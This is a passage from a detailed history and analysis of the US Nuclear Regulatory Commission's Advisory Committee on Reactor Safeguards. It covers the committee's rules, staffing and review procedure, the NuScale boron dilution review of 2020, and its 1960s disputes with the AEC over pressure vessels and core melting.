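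Members may not review work they did outside the committee. Under the bylaws, a member with a conflict may still ask factual questions, correct colleagues' mistakes and offer technical insights, but they should not criticize or endorse the work under review, suggest changes to the committee's letter or vote on it. The letter should name any members who recused themselves.

This compromise makes sense for a small committee. If the only fuel specialist has worked on the fuel under review, the other members still need to understand it. But the specialist decides which facts to explain, and that choice can influence colleagues as much as an open opinion would. A stricter rule would keep the specialist out of the room and leave the remaining members to judge a subject they know less well.

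The committee's chairman can waive the restrictions for a member in writing, after consulting the NRC's lawyers, and the NRC's chairman can do the same for the committee's chairman. The bylaws do not require either of them to publish a waiver.

The committee can also hire consultants when it lacks expertise, usually to help a subcommittee and write it a report. The same conflict-of-interest rules apply to them. In fiscal 2023, consultants' pay made up about 3% of the committee's spending.

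### Who the support staff work for

NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes the support office's two branches. One handles appointments, pay, travel, records and the budget. The other plans the meetings, prepares members for technical discussions and deals with the regulatory staff and the applicants. Part-time members depend heavily on the second branch. If the office's 23 staff in 2023 worked every weekday, they put in nearly four days between them for each day the members could work. The staff also had a lot of influence over what the members read and when.

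The NRC's regulatory staff do not supervise the committee, and in that sense it is independent of the NRC staff, as the NRC describes it. But the people in the support office are also NRC employees. One of them, the designated federal officer, must approve every meeting and agenda, must attend every meeting, and may end one early. The NRC's 2022 *Charter for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* already gave the officer these powers.

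Under the 2026 bylaws, the executive director and the designated federal officer must also keep the committee's discussions within the law, executive directives and Commission guidance. Members need the executive director's approval before giving a consultant any task. If they want to amend the bylaws, the executive director first checks the proposal for "agency acceptability." A director who wanted to keep an awkward subject off the agenda would have several ways to do it, though a cooperative director might never use these powers against the members.

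A 1977 law required the committee to set up two-year fellowships for engineers and scientists, who carry out particular tasks for it. The committee sets the criteria for choosing the fellows, which gives it more direct control over this source of help.

### Pressure from the Commission and the president

The Commission can still weaken the committee by leaving seats empty or declining to renew terms, as the 1957 act allowed.

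The committee had 14 members in fiscal 2014 and 2017, 10 in 2020, 12 in 2023 and 9 by January 2026. Membership therefore fell by more than a third after 2017 without any change in the law. Support staff also fell, from the equivalent of 33 full-time employees in 2014 to 23 in 2023. These figures don't prove that any Commission set out to weaken the committee, and membership did rise between 2020 and 2023.

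In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum needed for its legal duties. Since the law requires no particular number of members or staff, the order did not make clear how far to cut. A year later, Bailey cited the order in requesting the search, but also argued that the committee needed enough breadth and depth for a growing number of new reactor applications. The Commission approved the search within about two weeks, so it did not use the order to leave that seat empty. The search covered only one of the three terms ending in 2027.

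Bowen and colleagues argue that an independent committee can help protect the NRC's decisions from political influence, at a time when the administration has challenged the agency's independence. That protection is limited because the commissioners appoint the committee's members, so a president who can pressure the commissioners can also influence the committee. When the NRC announced in November 2026 that it was narrowing the committee's reviews, its press release included a supportive statement from Halnon (reprinted in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). He may have agreed with the change, but because members depend on the Commission, outsiders can't easily tell how much weight to give such a statement.

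The Commission has less control over what the members write. They normally draft their letters in public session, and a member who disagrees with the majority can attach comments to the published version.

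## How a review runs, from application to published letter

A review can begin before a company applies, and members draft their letter near the end. In March 2016, the committee first discussed a report from NuScale Power, which designs small reactors. NuScale applied for approval of its design ten months later, and the committee reported its conclusions in July 2020.

### What reaches the committee

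An ACRS flowchart shows where the committee's work comes from. The law requires it to review proposed reactors and safety standards, and the Commission also gives it other jobs, such as reviewing the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan. If members see a serious safety problem that nobody has referred to them, they have to explain to the Commission why they should review it, and the Commission can refuse.

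In spring 2026 the committee still had to review every application for a power reactor, but it could choose which parts to study closely. Under its May 2026 guidance (ACRS, 2026), members start looking for "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues as soon as the regulatory staff accept an application. The phrase comes from the committee's reading of the 2025 executive order, and the members decide which issues qualify.

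The committee has more freedom with topical reports. In these, a company explains one method or material, such as a new fuel or a way of calculating how the reactor behaves in an accident, so that the staff can approve it before the full application arrives. The lead member for the design recommends whether the committee should review the report. Guidance from ACRS (2025) told planners to assume that the committee would review every topical report, so the staff left time for these reviews. The 2026 guidance has no such default, and the committee can leave a report to the staff if the company uses an accepted method. This saves work, but as the 2025 guidance noted, members who skip a report may not raise a flaw in the method until the company has already based its safety analysis on it.

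### The subcommittee stage

In January 2026 the committee had three subcommittees, covering new reactors, reactor safety standards and plant operations. For a new reactor, the lead member divides the subject among colleagues and decides whether to bring in consultants. About two months before the formal review, members may ask for a briefing on the technology. The 2025 guidance warned them not to get ahead of the regulatory staff at this point, because they might influence the staff's evaluation, which they are supposed to judge independently.

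The staff then write an advanced safety evaluation report, a nearly finished version of their findings with no open questions. For a topical report, members should have the staff's draft at least four weeks before they meet. At the subcommittee meeting, the applicant presents the design, the staff present their evaluation, and the members question both.

Two members are enough for a subcommittee meeting. At the end, the subcommittee's chairman asks those present whether the full committee should take up the subject and whether the subject needs a letter. The subcommittee can recommend a course of action to the full committee, but it cannot itself advise the Commission or the staff.

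### Reviewing by problem instead of by chapter

The regulatory staff divide their evaluation into the same chapters as the application. NuScale's application had 21, on subjects such as the reactor, electric power, accident analysis and operating procedures. Specialists check each chapter against the rules. Bowen and colleagues describe this process as often siloed and based on compliance. They contrast it with the committee's top-down review, in which members start from the main dangers and follow each one through the whole plant.

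The staff and the committee differ mainly in emphasis, since the staff also analyze accidents and the committee also reads chapters. The difference matters most when a danger depends on several systems at once. For example, the cooling system can keep the fuel under water, the water can contain enough of the right chemical when the accident starts, and the operators can have a sensible plan for refilling the reactor. The three together can still cause an accident, and a specialist who checks only one of them may not notice the danger.

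The committee began its NuScale review chapter by chapter and changed its approach in September 2019. Individual members still read every chapter, but the committee concentrated on five subjects that cut across them:

- the emergency cooling system and its valves;
- the steam generators;
- boron dilution and return to criticality, two ways in which the chain reaction might restart after a shutdown;
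- the radioactive material that an accident could release;
- the overall estimate of risk.

### Writing the letter

The full committee hears the case after the subcommittee and can decide that no letter is needed. Under the NRC bylaws, a member who thinks this decision leaves a safety concern unaddressed can write personally to the Commission or the staff, but cannot use the committee's resources to prepare the technical argument.

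When a letter is planned, the lead member brings a draft. The applicant or the staff may see it beforehand to remove trade secrets and correct facts, but the bylaws do not provide for them to comment on its substance. The lead member reads the draft aloud, and colleagues raise their main objections. The committee then puts the text on a screen and edits it line by line, taking informal "soft" votes when members get stuck on wording. The guidance describes this as "time consuming and arduous." The finished letter is usually 200 to 350 lines long. In 2025, the committee normally finished two to four letters at each meeting.

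An ordinary decision needs a majority of the members present. A major decision needs a majority of the whole current membership, excluding anyone who is recused or unavailable for another compelling reason. With nine members, five make a quorum, so three votes could carry an ordinary decision, while a major one would need five. Any member can propose treating a decision as major. The chairman rules in cases of doubt, and the committee can overturn the ruling. A chairman who strongly favors one side of a controversial subject should let the vice chairman run that part of the meeting.

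Members who disagree with the letter should first try to persuade the others. If they fail, they have until the following Wednesday to write additional comments. Other members can endorse these comments, and the support staff attach them to the letter. The committee's template contains an example by Dana Powers, a former member, who agreed with his colleagues' technical conclusions but objected to their plan to certify a design while leaving part of it open.

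The rules let a member dissent without blocking the letter, but they also put pressure on the majority to find wording everyone can accept. A reader may therefore have trouble telling whether a mild sentence reflects mild concern or a compromise between members who were very worried and members who weren't.

### From the letter to the license

The committee sends its most important reports, including those on reactor applications, to the chairman of the NRC, and other letters to the executive director for operations, who heads the regulatory staff. Unless the committee states that it does not need a reply, the staff answer its recommendations in writing, saying what they will change or why they see no need to. The NRC's public index, *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports*, lists the date of each reply next to the letter, so outsiders can check whether the staff answered.

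The committee can write back if it finds the answer unsatisfactory. The staff meanwhile finish their final safety evaluation report, with or without the changes the committee wanted. If the committee and staff still disagree, the commissioners decide. Before the commissioners can issue a permit or license, they also need a separate environmental review, and there may be up to two hearings.

### Open meetings and trade secrets

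Full committee meetings are normally open to the public. Under NRC's *ACRS Procedures for Meetings* (2025), the agency publishes the agenda in advance and lets people attend in person or online. They can submit written comments or ask to speak, although committee members don't usually respond immediately. The agency posts transcripts of open sessions online.

The committee can close a session to discuss classified information, personnel or a company's trade secrets. Outsiders who have signed an agreement giving them access to the company's information may stay while the committee discusses it, but the NRC first consults the company about who may observe. The company therefore has some say over which outside experts hear the details they would need to criticize its design. The committee can also close sessions in which members draft a letter. ACRS (2020) warned in its July 2020 agenda that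 it might close part of the sessions in which members prepared their NuScale reports.

Bowen and colleagues give the shares for four recent fiscal years:

| Type of meeting | Share |
|---|---|
| Open | 54.9% |
| Partly closed | 38.4% |
| Closed | 6.7% |

A partly closed meeting typically has an open session followed by a closed one on proprietary information. The figures are counts of meetings, not hours, so a meeting closed for twenty minutes counts the same as one closed for most of the day.

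The law on advisory committees does not apply to subcommittee meetings, because the full committee always reviews what a subcommittee recommends. The NRC still announces them at least ten days ahead and lets the public watch and comment. But members can also meet the regulatory staff privately to discuss drafts that are not yet public, and under the 2025 procedures the NRC does not announce these "engagements". The shares above cover years that ended by September 2025, so we can learn little from them about how much work has since moved into these private meetings.

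At least one large review has relied on closed meetings. In July 2026, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supported a broad rewrite of the NRC's rules on reactor sites, accident analysis and quality assurance. It acknowledged "a number of closed Subcommittee Engagements" with the staff over the previous six months. Private talks let members comment while the staff can still easily change a draft, but outsiders can't see which objections the staff accepted or which ones the members dropped before writing the letter.

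### How NuScale's reactor works

NuScale's 2016 application was for a plant with up to 12 small reactors, or modules, in one building. Each module would produce 160 megawatts of heat and about 50 megawatts of electricity. It would sit inside a steel containment vessel in a large pool of water.

The reactor has no pumps to circulate its cooling water. Water heats up in the core and rises through a central chimney, the riser. It spills over the top, gives up its heat to the steam generators, and sinks through the surrounding space, the downcomer, back to the bottom of the core.

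The emergency cooling system has no pumps either. It consists of five valves that open on a signal or when the power fails. Three release steam from the reactor into the containment vessel, and two let water flow back. One valve of each kind is enough to cool the core. The plant does not need electricity to survive the accidents it is designed for, which removes many of the ways a large reactor can fail. However, this also makes its safety depend heavily on a few valves of a new type.

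### Boron dilution

The cooling water contains boron, an element that absorbs neutrons and so weakens the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind. Similarly, the drops that collect under the lid of a pot of boiling salt water are nearly fresh.

After some accidents, the water level in NuScale's reactor would fall below the top of the riser, and the normal circulation would stop. Water around the core would boil, and the steam would condense on the cooler steam generators and vessel wall. The condensed water would run down into the downcomer, which would slowly fill with water containing almost no boron. The core would remain covered, with plenty of boron around it, and the chain reaction would remain off.

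The water in the downcomer becomes dangerous if something pushes it into the core. Operators could cause this by refilling the reactor to bring it back to a normal state, which would seem the safe thing to do. Once the water level reached the top of the riser, circulation would start again and could sweep a large volume of cold, nearly boron-free water into the core before it had time to mix. The chain reaction might then restart fast enough to damage the fuel.

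Committee meetings drew attention to dilution in the downcomer, and NuScale then wrote an internal report on the problem on February 27, 2020. This account comes from the NRC's reply to Shanlai Lu, a staff engineer who objected to the approval of NuScale's solution. In *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, Lu (2020) wrote that the company had changed its emergency cooling design in response to the committee's comments. The change came more than three years after NuScale had applied, when the committee had already been through all the chapters once. The case is good evidence for reviewing by problem, but it also shows that the committee took a long time to find this one.

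NuScale's changes included holes in the riser, through which water containing boron could flow into the downcomer and mix. This worked for accidents in which the water stayed above the holes. But once the emergency valves opened, the water level would drop below them, and the boron in the downcomer could become too dilute within a few hours.

On June 1, while NuScale was still working on the changes, the committee wrote that it could not "reach a final conclusion on the safety of the NuScale design" until the company had resolved the issue to its satisfaction. The NRC's regulatory staff answered point by point in *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020). They promised to keep evaluating the design on most points, but replied to this one only that the staff "acknowledges the ACRS's viewpoint." The reply went out in the name of Ho Nieh, who then ran the NRC's reactor office and was chairman of the agency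 by 2026.

### The letter of July 29, 2020

The committee gave its verdict eight weeks after the June letter, in ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020). Like most of its letters, this one begins with conclusions and recommendations, so that a commissioner who reads only the first page knows what the committee wants. There were four:

1. There was reasonable assurance that the reactor could be built and operated without undue risk to the public.
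2. The staff should issue their final safety evaluation report.
3. The NRC should approve the design except for three parts: a shielding wall, the system for monitoring gas after an accident, and the strength and leak-tightness of the steam generator tubes.
4. The committee wanted to review the valves, a plan for recovering from boron dilution, and an updated risk assessment at a later date.

When the NRC approves a standard design, it normally settles the design's safety questions for every plant that uses it, a legal effect called finality. The third recommendation was to withhold finality from three parts of the design, so that the agency could approve the rest and still require a future applicant to prove that those parts were safe.

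A short background section describes the reactor, the application and how the committee reviewed it. The discussion that follows contains most of the doubts.

| Issue | What the committee found | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency valves | A modified design had passed its tests, but deposits might impair the valves over years of use | Tests that reflected long service in hot, radioactive water containing boron |
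| Boron dilution | NuScale had dealt with it for some accidents, but not after the emergency valves opened | A recovery strategy with a stronger technical basis |
| Return to criticality | The chain reaction could restart at up to 2% of full power | No change to this design, but no precedent for later ones |
| Steam generators | Nobody had yet shown that the tubes would withstand unstable flow and wear | More testing before this part became final |
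| Risk estimate | The calculated risk was very low, but the estimate did not properly cover boron dilution | An update when someone applied to build a plant |

Return to criticality is a separate problem from boron dilution. It could happen if the most powerful control rod failed to drop into the core and stayed out for a day or two while the fuel was near the end of its use and the water was cold and low in boron. Because of this possibility, the design did not fully meet an NRC rule on shutting reactors down, so NuScale asked for an exemption. The committee accepted the exemption because the event was unlikely and slow, and would not overheat the fuel.

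Committee members disagreed about this and about the steam generators. Some thought NuScale should have strengthened the shutdown equipment instead of relying on an exemption, and some thought it should have finished the steam generator work before getting approval. The letter records both disagreements in its main text, without naming the members in the minority or giving their number, and has no additional comments attached. It still reveals more about disagreement within the committee than the Detroit letter of 1956 did.

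The letter ends with a summary that repeats the main recommendations, followed by lists of the meetings and documents behind them. Subcommittees held 20 of the 40 meetings, and the full committee held the other 20. Bowen and colleagues count 27 reports. The committee's list also has 27 entries, but two appear to be replies from the staff, so the committee probably wrote 26 reports, including the final letter.

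### What "reasonable assurance" means

The NRC's rules required the committee to report on the parts of NuScale's application "which concern safety," but the letter cites no numerical test for whether a design is safe enough. The committee used a traditional standard, "reasonable assurance that it can be constructed and operated without undue risk" to public health and safety. It had applied a similar standard in 1956, when it found too little information "to give assurance" that the Detroit reactor would operate safely.

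The words "undue" and "reasonable" leave room for judgment, because they allow a reactor to pose some risk and the evidence to leave some doubt. The Commission has numerical goals for the likelihood of serious accidents, and NuScale's calculated risk was far below them. But the committee wrote in the same letter that it could not yet validate that result with confidence, so its favorable conclusion could not have rested mainly on the number. It had to weigh the simplicity of the design and the tests already done against the gaps it had found.

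Another reason the committee could accept an unfinished answer on boron in 2020 was that it was reviewing only a design. Design approval alone does not allow anyone to run a reactor. A company that wanted to build NuScale's plant would still need a license, and the committee expected to review that application too, so it would have another chance to object before any fuel went into a reactor. The same gap would have been much harder to excuse in a review of an operating license.

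Even so, the first conclusion is more reassuring than the discussion supports. It states that the reactor can be operated without undue risk, but the discussion describes an accident in which the operators' recovery actions might damage the core, and for which nobody had yet demonstrated a safe procedure. The committee could have made the first conclusion depend on solving that problem. Its guidance asks for letters that informed members of the public can easily understand. In August, however, Sarah Fields of the public interest group Uranium Watch told the committee that it had not clearly explained its concerns about boron, according to its own ACRS meeting summary.

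### The disagreement that stayed open

The staff replied on August 25. Margaret Doane, the executive director for operations, agreed that the NRC should approve the design with the three exclusions, as World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reported. She expected a future license application to include more information on the exclusions, and she praised the committee's focus on critical issues.

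The two sides still disagreed about boron. The staff had concluded that dilution would not damage the core, so the risk assessment did not need to include it. José March-Leuba, who chaired the committee's subcommittee on accident analysis, pointed out that the staff relied on two research papers they had not covered in detail in their evaluation or their presentations to the committee. March-Leuba (2020), in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, described three ways of refilling the reactor that could restart the circulation while boron-free water remained near the steam generators. As far as he knew, nobody had fully analyzed any of them. He thought it reasonable to wait until the rest of the plant had been designed, but he wanted a thorough review before the NRC licensed a plant.

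In November, ACRS (2020) told Doane that it disagreed with the staff's response to three of its recommendations on boron. It did not ask for a reply and planned to return to the subject when someone applied for a license. Since the committee and the staff both wanted the design approved, the commissioners did not have to settle the technical argument before approving it.

By then NuScale already intended to sell a different design from the approved one. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists noted the difference in Utility Dive's report on the completion of the staff's review. In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version, with 77 megawatts of electricity per module instead of 50.

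Because the committee had to review the new application, it could check whether its earlier concerns had been addressed. According to Bowen and colleagues, it found that NuScale had changed the design to address boron dilution and return to criticality, and had supplied a summary of tests on certain valves. This time the committee recommended that the NRC issue both the staff's evaluation and the design approval.

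## When the committee and the government's own safety staff disagreed

In 2020 the regulatory staff could answer the committee's argument about boron with their own analysis, which they could not have done in 1955, when they still relied on the committee for much of the analysis.

*Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history of nuclear regulation from 1963 to 1971, reports that the committee had more prestige than the staff in the early years, but that the gap narrowed as the staff gained people and technical skill. The AEC had 32 engineers reviewing reactor applications by 1964 and more than twice as many by the end of 1967. Harold Price, who still ran the staff, had reported directly to the commissioners since 1961. Before that, he had worked under the general manager, who also oversaw the divisions that developed reactors.

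### Two reviews of every plant

The staff sent the committee a copy of each application as soon as it arrived, and both reviewed it at the same time. The utility and the reactor manufacturer answered questions from the staff and the committee in separate meetings. A three-member licensing board then held the public hearing, and some boards had begun to review the safety case a third time. One observer suggested that applicants started the process with little idea of what it would involve.

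The arrangement was awkward for the staff too. The committee addressed its letters to the AEC's chairman, so the staff's superiors saw any criticism of its work. Staff officials were also in the room when the commissioners met the committee to discuss a letter. It was unclear whether the committee or the staff led. The committee set its own agenda and did not have to agree with the staff, but in practice no applicant went to a hearing if the staff opposed the permit.

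The committee was sometimes less cautious than the staff. In the fall of 1964 the staff opposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, partly because nobody could test the company's design for protecting the plant from earthquakes. The committee was irritated and replied that engineers could not test every new safety feature and had to rely on "the laws of physics" and on "properly verified engineering principles."

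In January 1965 the AEC asked a seven-member panel under William Mitchell, its former general counsel, to simplify licensing. Six of the seven worked for or advised utilities and reactor manufacturers. The exception was Manson Benedict of MIT, who had been on the safeguards committee in 1957. The panel reported in July that a construction permit took at least a year and should take about six months. It described the staff's review as "the public's primary protection" and wanted the safeguards committee to choose which applications to examine, so that it would "function as an advisory committee instead of a second regulatory staff." Most of the panel had an interest in faster permits, but they were right that the committee duplicated the staff's work.

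Congress kept mandatory review. In August ACRS agreed with the panel that the industry needed written safety criteria, and noted that it had asked for them in 1959. Without such criteria, the staff and the committee each judged a plant largely by experience, and an applicant could not know in advance what would satisfy both.

Orders for reactors then rose much faster than anyone could hire reviewers. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as many cases. By 1970 the staff took more than 18 months on average to process an application for a construction permit.

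### The pressure vessel letter of November 1965

A pressure vessel is the steel container that holds a reactor's core and cooling water. In the 1960s its walls were three to ten inches thick. Designers assumed it would never burst, so they built nothing into the plant to deal with a burst. A large break could drain the core, disable the safety systems and throw pieces of metal through the containment.

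The assumption rested on the good record of industrial pressure vessels built to the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In April 1965 C. Rogers McCullough, the committee's former chairman, pointed out that this record depended on regular inspection, which reactor vessels had not received. Nobody was sure how years of radiation would affect the steel. Below a certain temperature, called the nil ductility temperature, steel can crack suddenly instead of stretching first, and neutrons raise that temperature. According to Nuclear News, a very large heat exchanger had failed in 1964 during a test near its nil ductility temperature.

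The question became urgent with Dresden 2, a reactor that Commonwealth Edison wanted to build about 40 miles from Chicago. It would produce 2,255 megawatts of heat, three times as much as the reactor already on the site. David Okrent, a committee member and physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, pressed the utility and General Electric on what would happen if the vessel broke. A General Electric representative thought the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

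The members disagreed about whether a complete break was possible. They settled on approving Dresden 2, because it was far from any large city, and writing separately to the Commission about vessels in general. Both letters are dated November 24, 1965. In the approval letter, the ACRS described General Electric's experiments, including those on emergency cooling, as "still preliminary."

The general letter, ACRS's *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), takes up less than two pages. The committee called a sudden major failure very unlikely and made two requests. One was to make a break even less likely, through better stress analysis, better inspection during manufacture and service, and more study of how cracks spread and steel turns brittle. The other was to find ways for a plant to survive a break:

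- The containment should withstand the pressure and stop any flying metal.
- Core cooling should work even if the vessel moved or split.
- If the containment might still fail, something else should prevent a large uncontrolled release of radioactivity.

The committee saw no "undue hazard" at the time, but it expected these features to become "desirable, even prudent" in many future plants as reactors grew larger, more numerous and closer to cities.

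The AEC published the letter with its own statement attached, which it had never done before. In the statement, the AEC promised more research and said it would keep judging each reactor case by case. The industry was openly hostile. "We always have to prove-they can just think, opine," one representative complained. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made the vessels, believed the company had reduced the chance of a massive failure to zero. The critics had a point. The committee had no evidence that a vessel would burst, and a few months earlier it had told the staff to trust engineering judgment. But nobody had run vessels of this size for years under radiation, so the manufacturer could not have known that the risk was zero.

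The staff acted on the first request. They told the industry they would check whether inspectors could examine a vessel for cracks once it was in service. In August 1967 they issued detailed criteria for designing, building and testing vessels, although the AEC normally left such details to outside engineering bodies. Industry experts protested that current technology could not meet some of the criteria, but the engineering society eventually adopted several of them.

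The second request made much less progress. In its August 1966 letter on the Indian Point 2 reactor, which the NRC has published, the committee welcomed concrete shielding that would protect the containment if the vessel split. But it wanted extra protection mainly for plants near cities, and the staff answered that any requirement for a city plant would have to apply everywhere. In July 1968 the members drafted a letter that praised the progress on inspection and pressed again for designs that could survive a vessel break. They never sent it, for reasons Walker could not establish. Okrent made the same argument in comments attached to the committee's approval of two reactors at Zion, Illinois.

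The first request was easier to accept because it mostly meant more careful manufacture and inspection. The second meant redesigning plants to survive an accident that their builders did not believe could happen, and nobody had worked out how much that would cost.

### Why larger reactors changed the problem

In the early 1960s, reactor experts expected the containment to hold even if the fuel melted through the vessel. They became less sure as reactors grew. A larger reactor has more heat to remove after shutdown. By the Geneva paper's formula, Dresden 2 would still give off about 16 megawatts of heat one day after shutdown, compared with a little under 2 for the paper's 250-megawatt example. Manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion.

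If the emergency cooling failed, molten fuel might melt through the vessel, then through the concrete floor of the containment and into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be heading down, as if toward China. The fuel might also break the containment sooner by setting off a steam or chemical explosion.

Until then the containment had been a separate line of defense that would protect the public even if the cooling failed. In a large reactor, a cooling failure could also destroy the containment, so public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested in a real accident.

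In the summer of 1966 the committee was reviewing applications for two reactors, Indian Point 2 and Dresden 3. Consolidated Edison wanted to build Indian Point 2 on the Hudson River north of New York City. It would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, three times as much as the reactor next to it. Dresden 3 was a copy of Dresden 2. Theos Thompson, an MIT professor who chaired the subcommittee on Indian Point 2, had expected the Dresden 3 review to be very easy. Then members asked what would happen if the core melted, and neither Commonwealth Edison nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer.

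The subcommittee put the same question to Consolidated Edison and its manufacturer, Westinghouse, on June 23. Gaske (1966), in *Minutes of Indian Point 2 Subcommittee Meeting*, recorded Westinghouse's timetable for a core that received no emergency cooling:

| Time after the pipe breaks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | The cooling water has finished rushing out |
| 145 seconds | The first part of the core melts |
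| 575 seconds | The bottom of the vessel is dry |
| 2,300 seconds (38 minutes) | Fuel melts through the vessel |

Westinghouse argued that water around the outside of the vessel could prevent the last step, even with 60% of the core molten at the bottom. It had no experimental evidence that enough heat would pass through the steel. It was also considering placing a steel tank lined with firebrick under the vessel to catch the fuel.

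The staff had no better answer, and one of them, Boyd, acknowledged that their position was inconsistent. They assumed that the core would melt when they calculated how much radioactive material might escape from the fuel, but assumed that no troublesome molten mass would form when they considered what might threaten the containment. The staff had also asked the committee's office whether it wanted written information on core melting, and had then told both applicants that neither the committee nor the staff was requesting any. Commonwealth Edison replied that it would submit nothing in writing for Dresden 3.

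The same meeting produced a small success on pressure vessels. Consolidated Edison agreed to test all the bolts holding down the vessel's lid at each refueling, instead of half of them as it had planned. If all the bolts failed at once, the lid could fly through the top of the containment.

### The letter the committee held back

By August both manufacturers had improved their emergency cooling. ACRS lists a high-pressure injection system for Dresden 3, a system for flooding the vessel quickly, two core sprays and a supply of river water. Commonwealth Edison promised equivalent changes to Dresden 2. Indian Point 2 would have two flooding systems and the tank under the vessel.

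The committee approved both plants on August 16. It still thought Indian Point 2's cooling systems needed more capacity, but it believed the company could settle this during construction, according to a letter in the NRC's files that quotes the decision. It wanted to review the final design.

Some members would not have accepted this on its own. As with the pressure vessels, the committee had agreed to approve the plants and also send the AEC a general letter. Okrent, who was chairman that year, drafted it with Harry Monson and Nunzio Palladino. They wanted the AEC to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find ways for a reactor to withstand a molten core if the cooling failed. They hoped design work and research could reach "a high state of development" within two years. They wrote that existing designs were good enough for remote sites, but that people near cities needed "still greater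 protection."

The AEC had complained that the 1965 letter came without warning, so this time the committee showed Price the draft, and he passed it to the commissioners. On September 8 they asked the committee not to send it, because it "might lead to misunderstanding by the public." Indian Point 2 already faced some local opposition. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, offered to set up a task force on core melting and emergency cooling, and asked the committee to wait for its report.

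The committee agreed, although several members protested that they had approved the two plants on the understanding that the letter would follow. Others thought the task force was a good idea and worried that hasty action would help critics in the industry who called the committee capricious or hostile to reactors. The committee had signed both approvals three weeks earlier, so it had little left to bargain with.

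The 1957 law required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on applications, but not general letters like this draft. The committee also held all its discussions in private, according to ACRS's *PL-89-487, Amending Section 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1966). Outsiders could therefore read the two approvals but not the letter that some members considered part of the bargain.

The staff and the committee both thought a core melt with failed cooling was very unlikely. They disagreed about what to do about it, largely because they disagreed about where reactors should go. The staff did not want reactors in or near large cities for the foreseeable future, so they saw no urgent need for features that would make such sites acceptable. The committee was more open to city sites in the long run, so it cared more about those features. The staff were also under more pressure to keep applications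 moving. The Commission was worried about costs and delays just as utilities were ordering reactors in record numbers.

On October 12, a week after fuel melted in the Detroit reactor, the committee sent Seaborg a milder letter about research. It listed molten cores and emergency cooling first, and suggested testing real spray and flooding systems under accident conditions. The NRC has also published this letter.

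### What the task force concluded in 1967

Price chose William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a former committee member, to lead the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from national laboratories and nonprofit institutes that the AEC funded. The AEC wanted a report in about two months, but the task force took a year.

Ergen warned the committee in December 1966 that the task force's membership might make its report too optimistic. He and a minority of the members thought many of the draft conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact." They considered writing a dissent but dropped the idea when the other members agreed to some revisions. The AEC then asked for further changes so that readers would not take the accident descriptions out of context.

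The report appeared in October 1967. Walker regards it as the first official public statement that a loss of cooling could lead to a breach of containment. If the largest cooling pipe broke and the emergency cooling failed, molten fuel seemed likely to get through the containment within a few hours to a few days. The task force nevertheless thought the AEC could place "sufficient reliance" on existing types of emergency cooling, as long as it checked each plant's system carefully. It recommended more research on cooling and higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves. It proposed only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could withstand a molten core, which the committee had wanted most.

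The AEC published the report but tried not to draw attention to it. The press release gave no hint of the findings, and the agency withdrew the report's number, which made copies harder to get.

The staff and the committee both found the task force too confident. The staff told the committee that existing tests did not adequately show that the cooling systems would work. The task force had also paid too little attention to a chemical reaction between steam and zirconium, the metal around the fuel. The reaction starts well below zirconium's melting point of 3,600 degrees Fahrenheit, gives off heat and hydrogen, and can make the metal so brittle that the core falls apart and becomes much harder to cool.

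In February 1968 the committee thanked the task force for "a valuable service" but regretted that the task force had found so little on new designs. It publicly asked the AEC again to study how a plant could cope with a molten core. The members had drafted a letter making much the same request eighteen months earlier, and the AEC had still not required any plant to be able to survive a core melt.

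### Pressing a point without a veto

Delay worked best on individual plants. General Electric and Westinghouse improved their emergency cooling within about two months of the June meetings, because the committee would not act on the applications until the companies had dealt with its questions. But delay can only get an applicant to do what it knows how to do, and neither company knew how to stop a molten core. Delay also provokes opposition. In November 1966 Robert Richards of General Electric complained to the staff about "contractual confusion, delays, [and] added cost." Two years later Congressman Craig Hosmer received a standing ovation from an industry audience after suggesting, half in jest, that Congress abolish the committee.

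With a conditional approval, the committee let construction start and returned to the open questions before the plant received its operating license. This worked fairly well at Dresden 2. According to a later ACRS letter, after the utility received its construction permit, it agreed to add better emergency cooling, flood protection for the cooling pumps and an earthquake recorder, all of which can go into a half-built plant. But a condition is a poor way to deal with a doubt about the basic design, because a change such as a larger containment can't be made once the plant is half-built, at least not cheaply.

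A general letter covers every plant and doesn't single out one company, but no company has to answer it before building. The AEC could respond by promising research, and the research was slow. The main project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small reactor in Idaho from which researchers would deliberately drain the cooling water. In 1963 the AEC hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. In 1964 it planned the main accident test for the winter of 1968, and by mid-1965 it had moved the test to April 1969. By September 1967 the contractor did not expect to test emergency cooling on a nuclear core until 1971. Meanwhile, utilities ordered dozens of reactors. In November 1969 ACRS was still complaining about a lag in high-priority safety studies.

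Publication forces the staff and industry to respond, and the vessel letter got a quicker response than the unpublished draft on core melting. But the angry reaction to the vessel letter also made the committee more careful the following year, when it showed the AEC the core melting draft and then decided not to publish it. Publicity can therefore discourage later warnings, which is close to what the AEC predicted when it opposed publication in 1957.

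Much of the committee's influence came from questions in private meetings, which left little public trace. Lochbaum (2014), in *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference*, recalls that when he taught reactor technology at the NRC in 2009 and 2010, his students asked whether General Electric had improved its emergency cooling voluntarily or because the AEC required it. He checked several documents before finding the answer in a manuscript of nearly 1,100 pages by Okrent. Okrent also published a book on the subject, *Nuclear Reactor Safety, On the History of the Regulatory Process* (1983).

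### The list of generic issues
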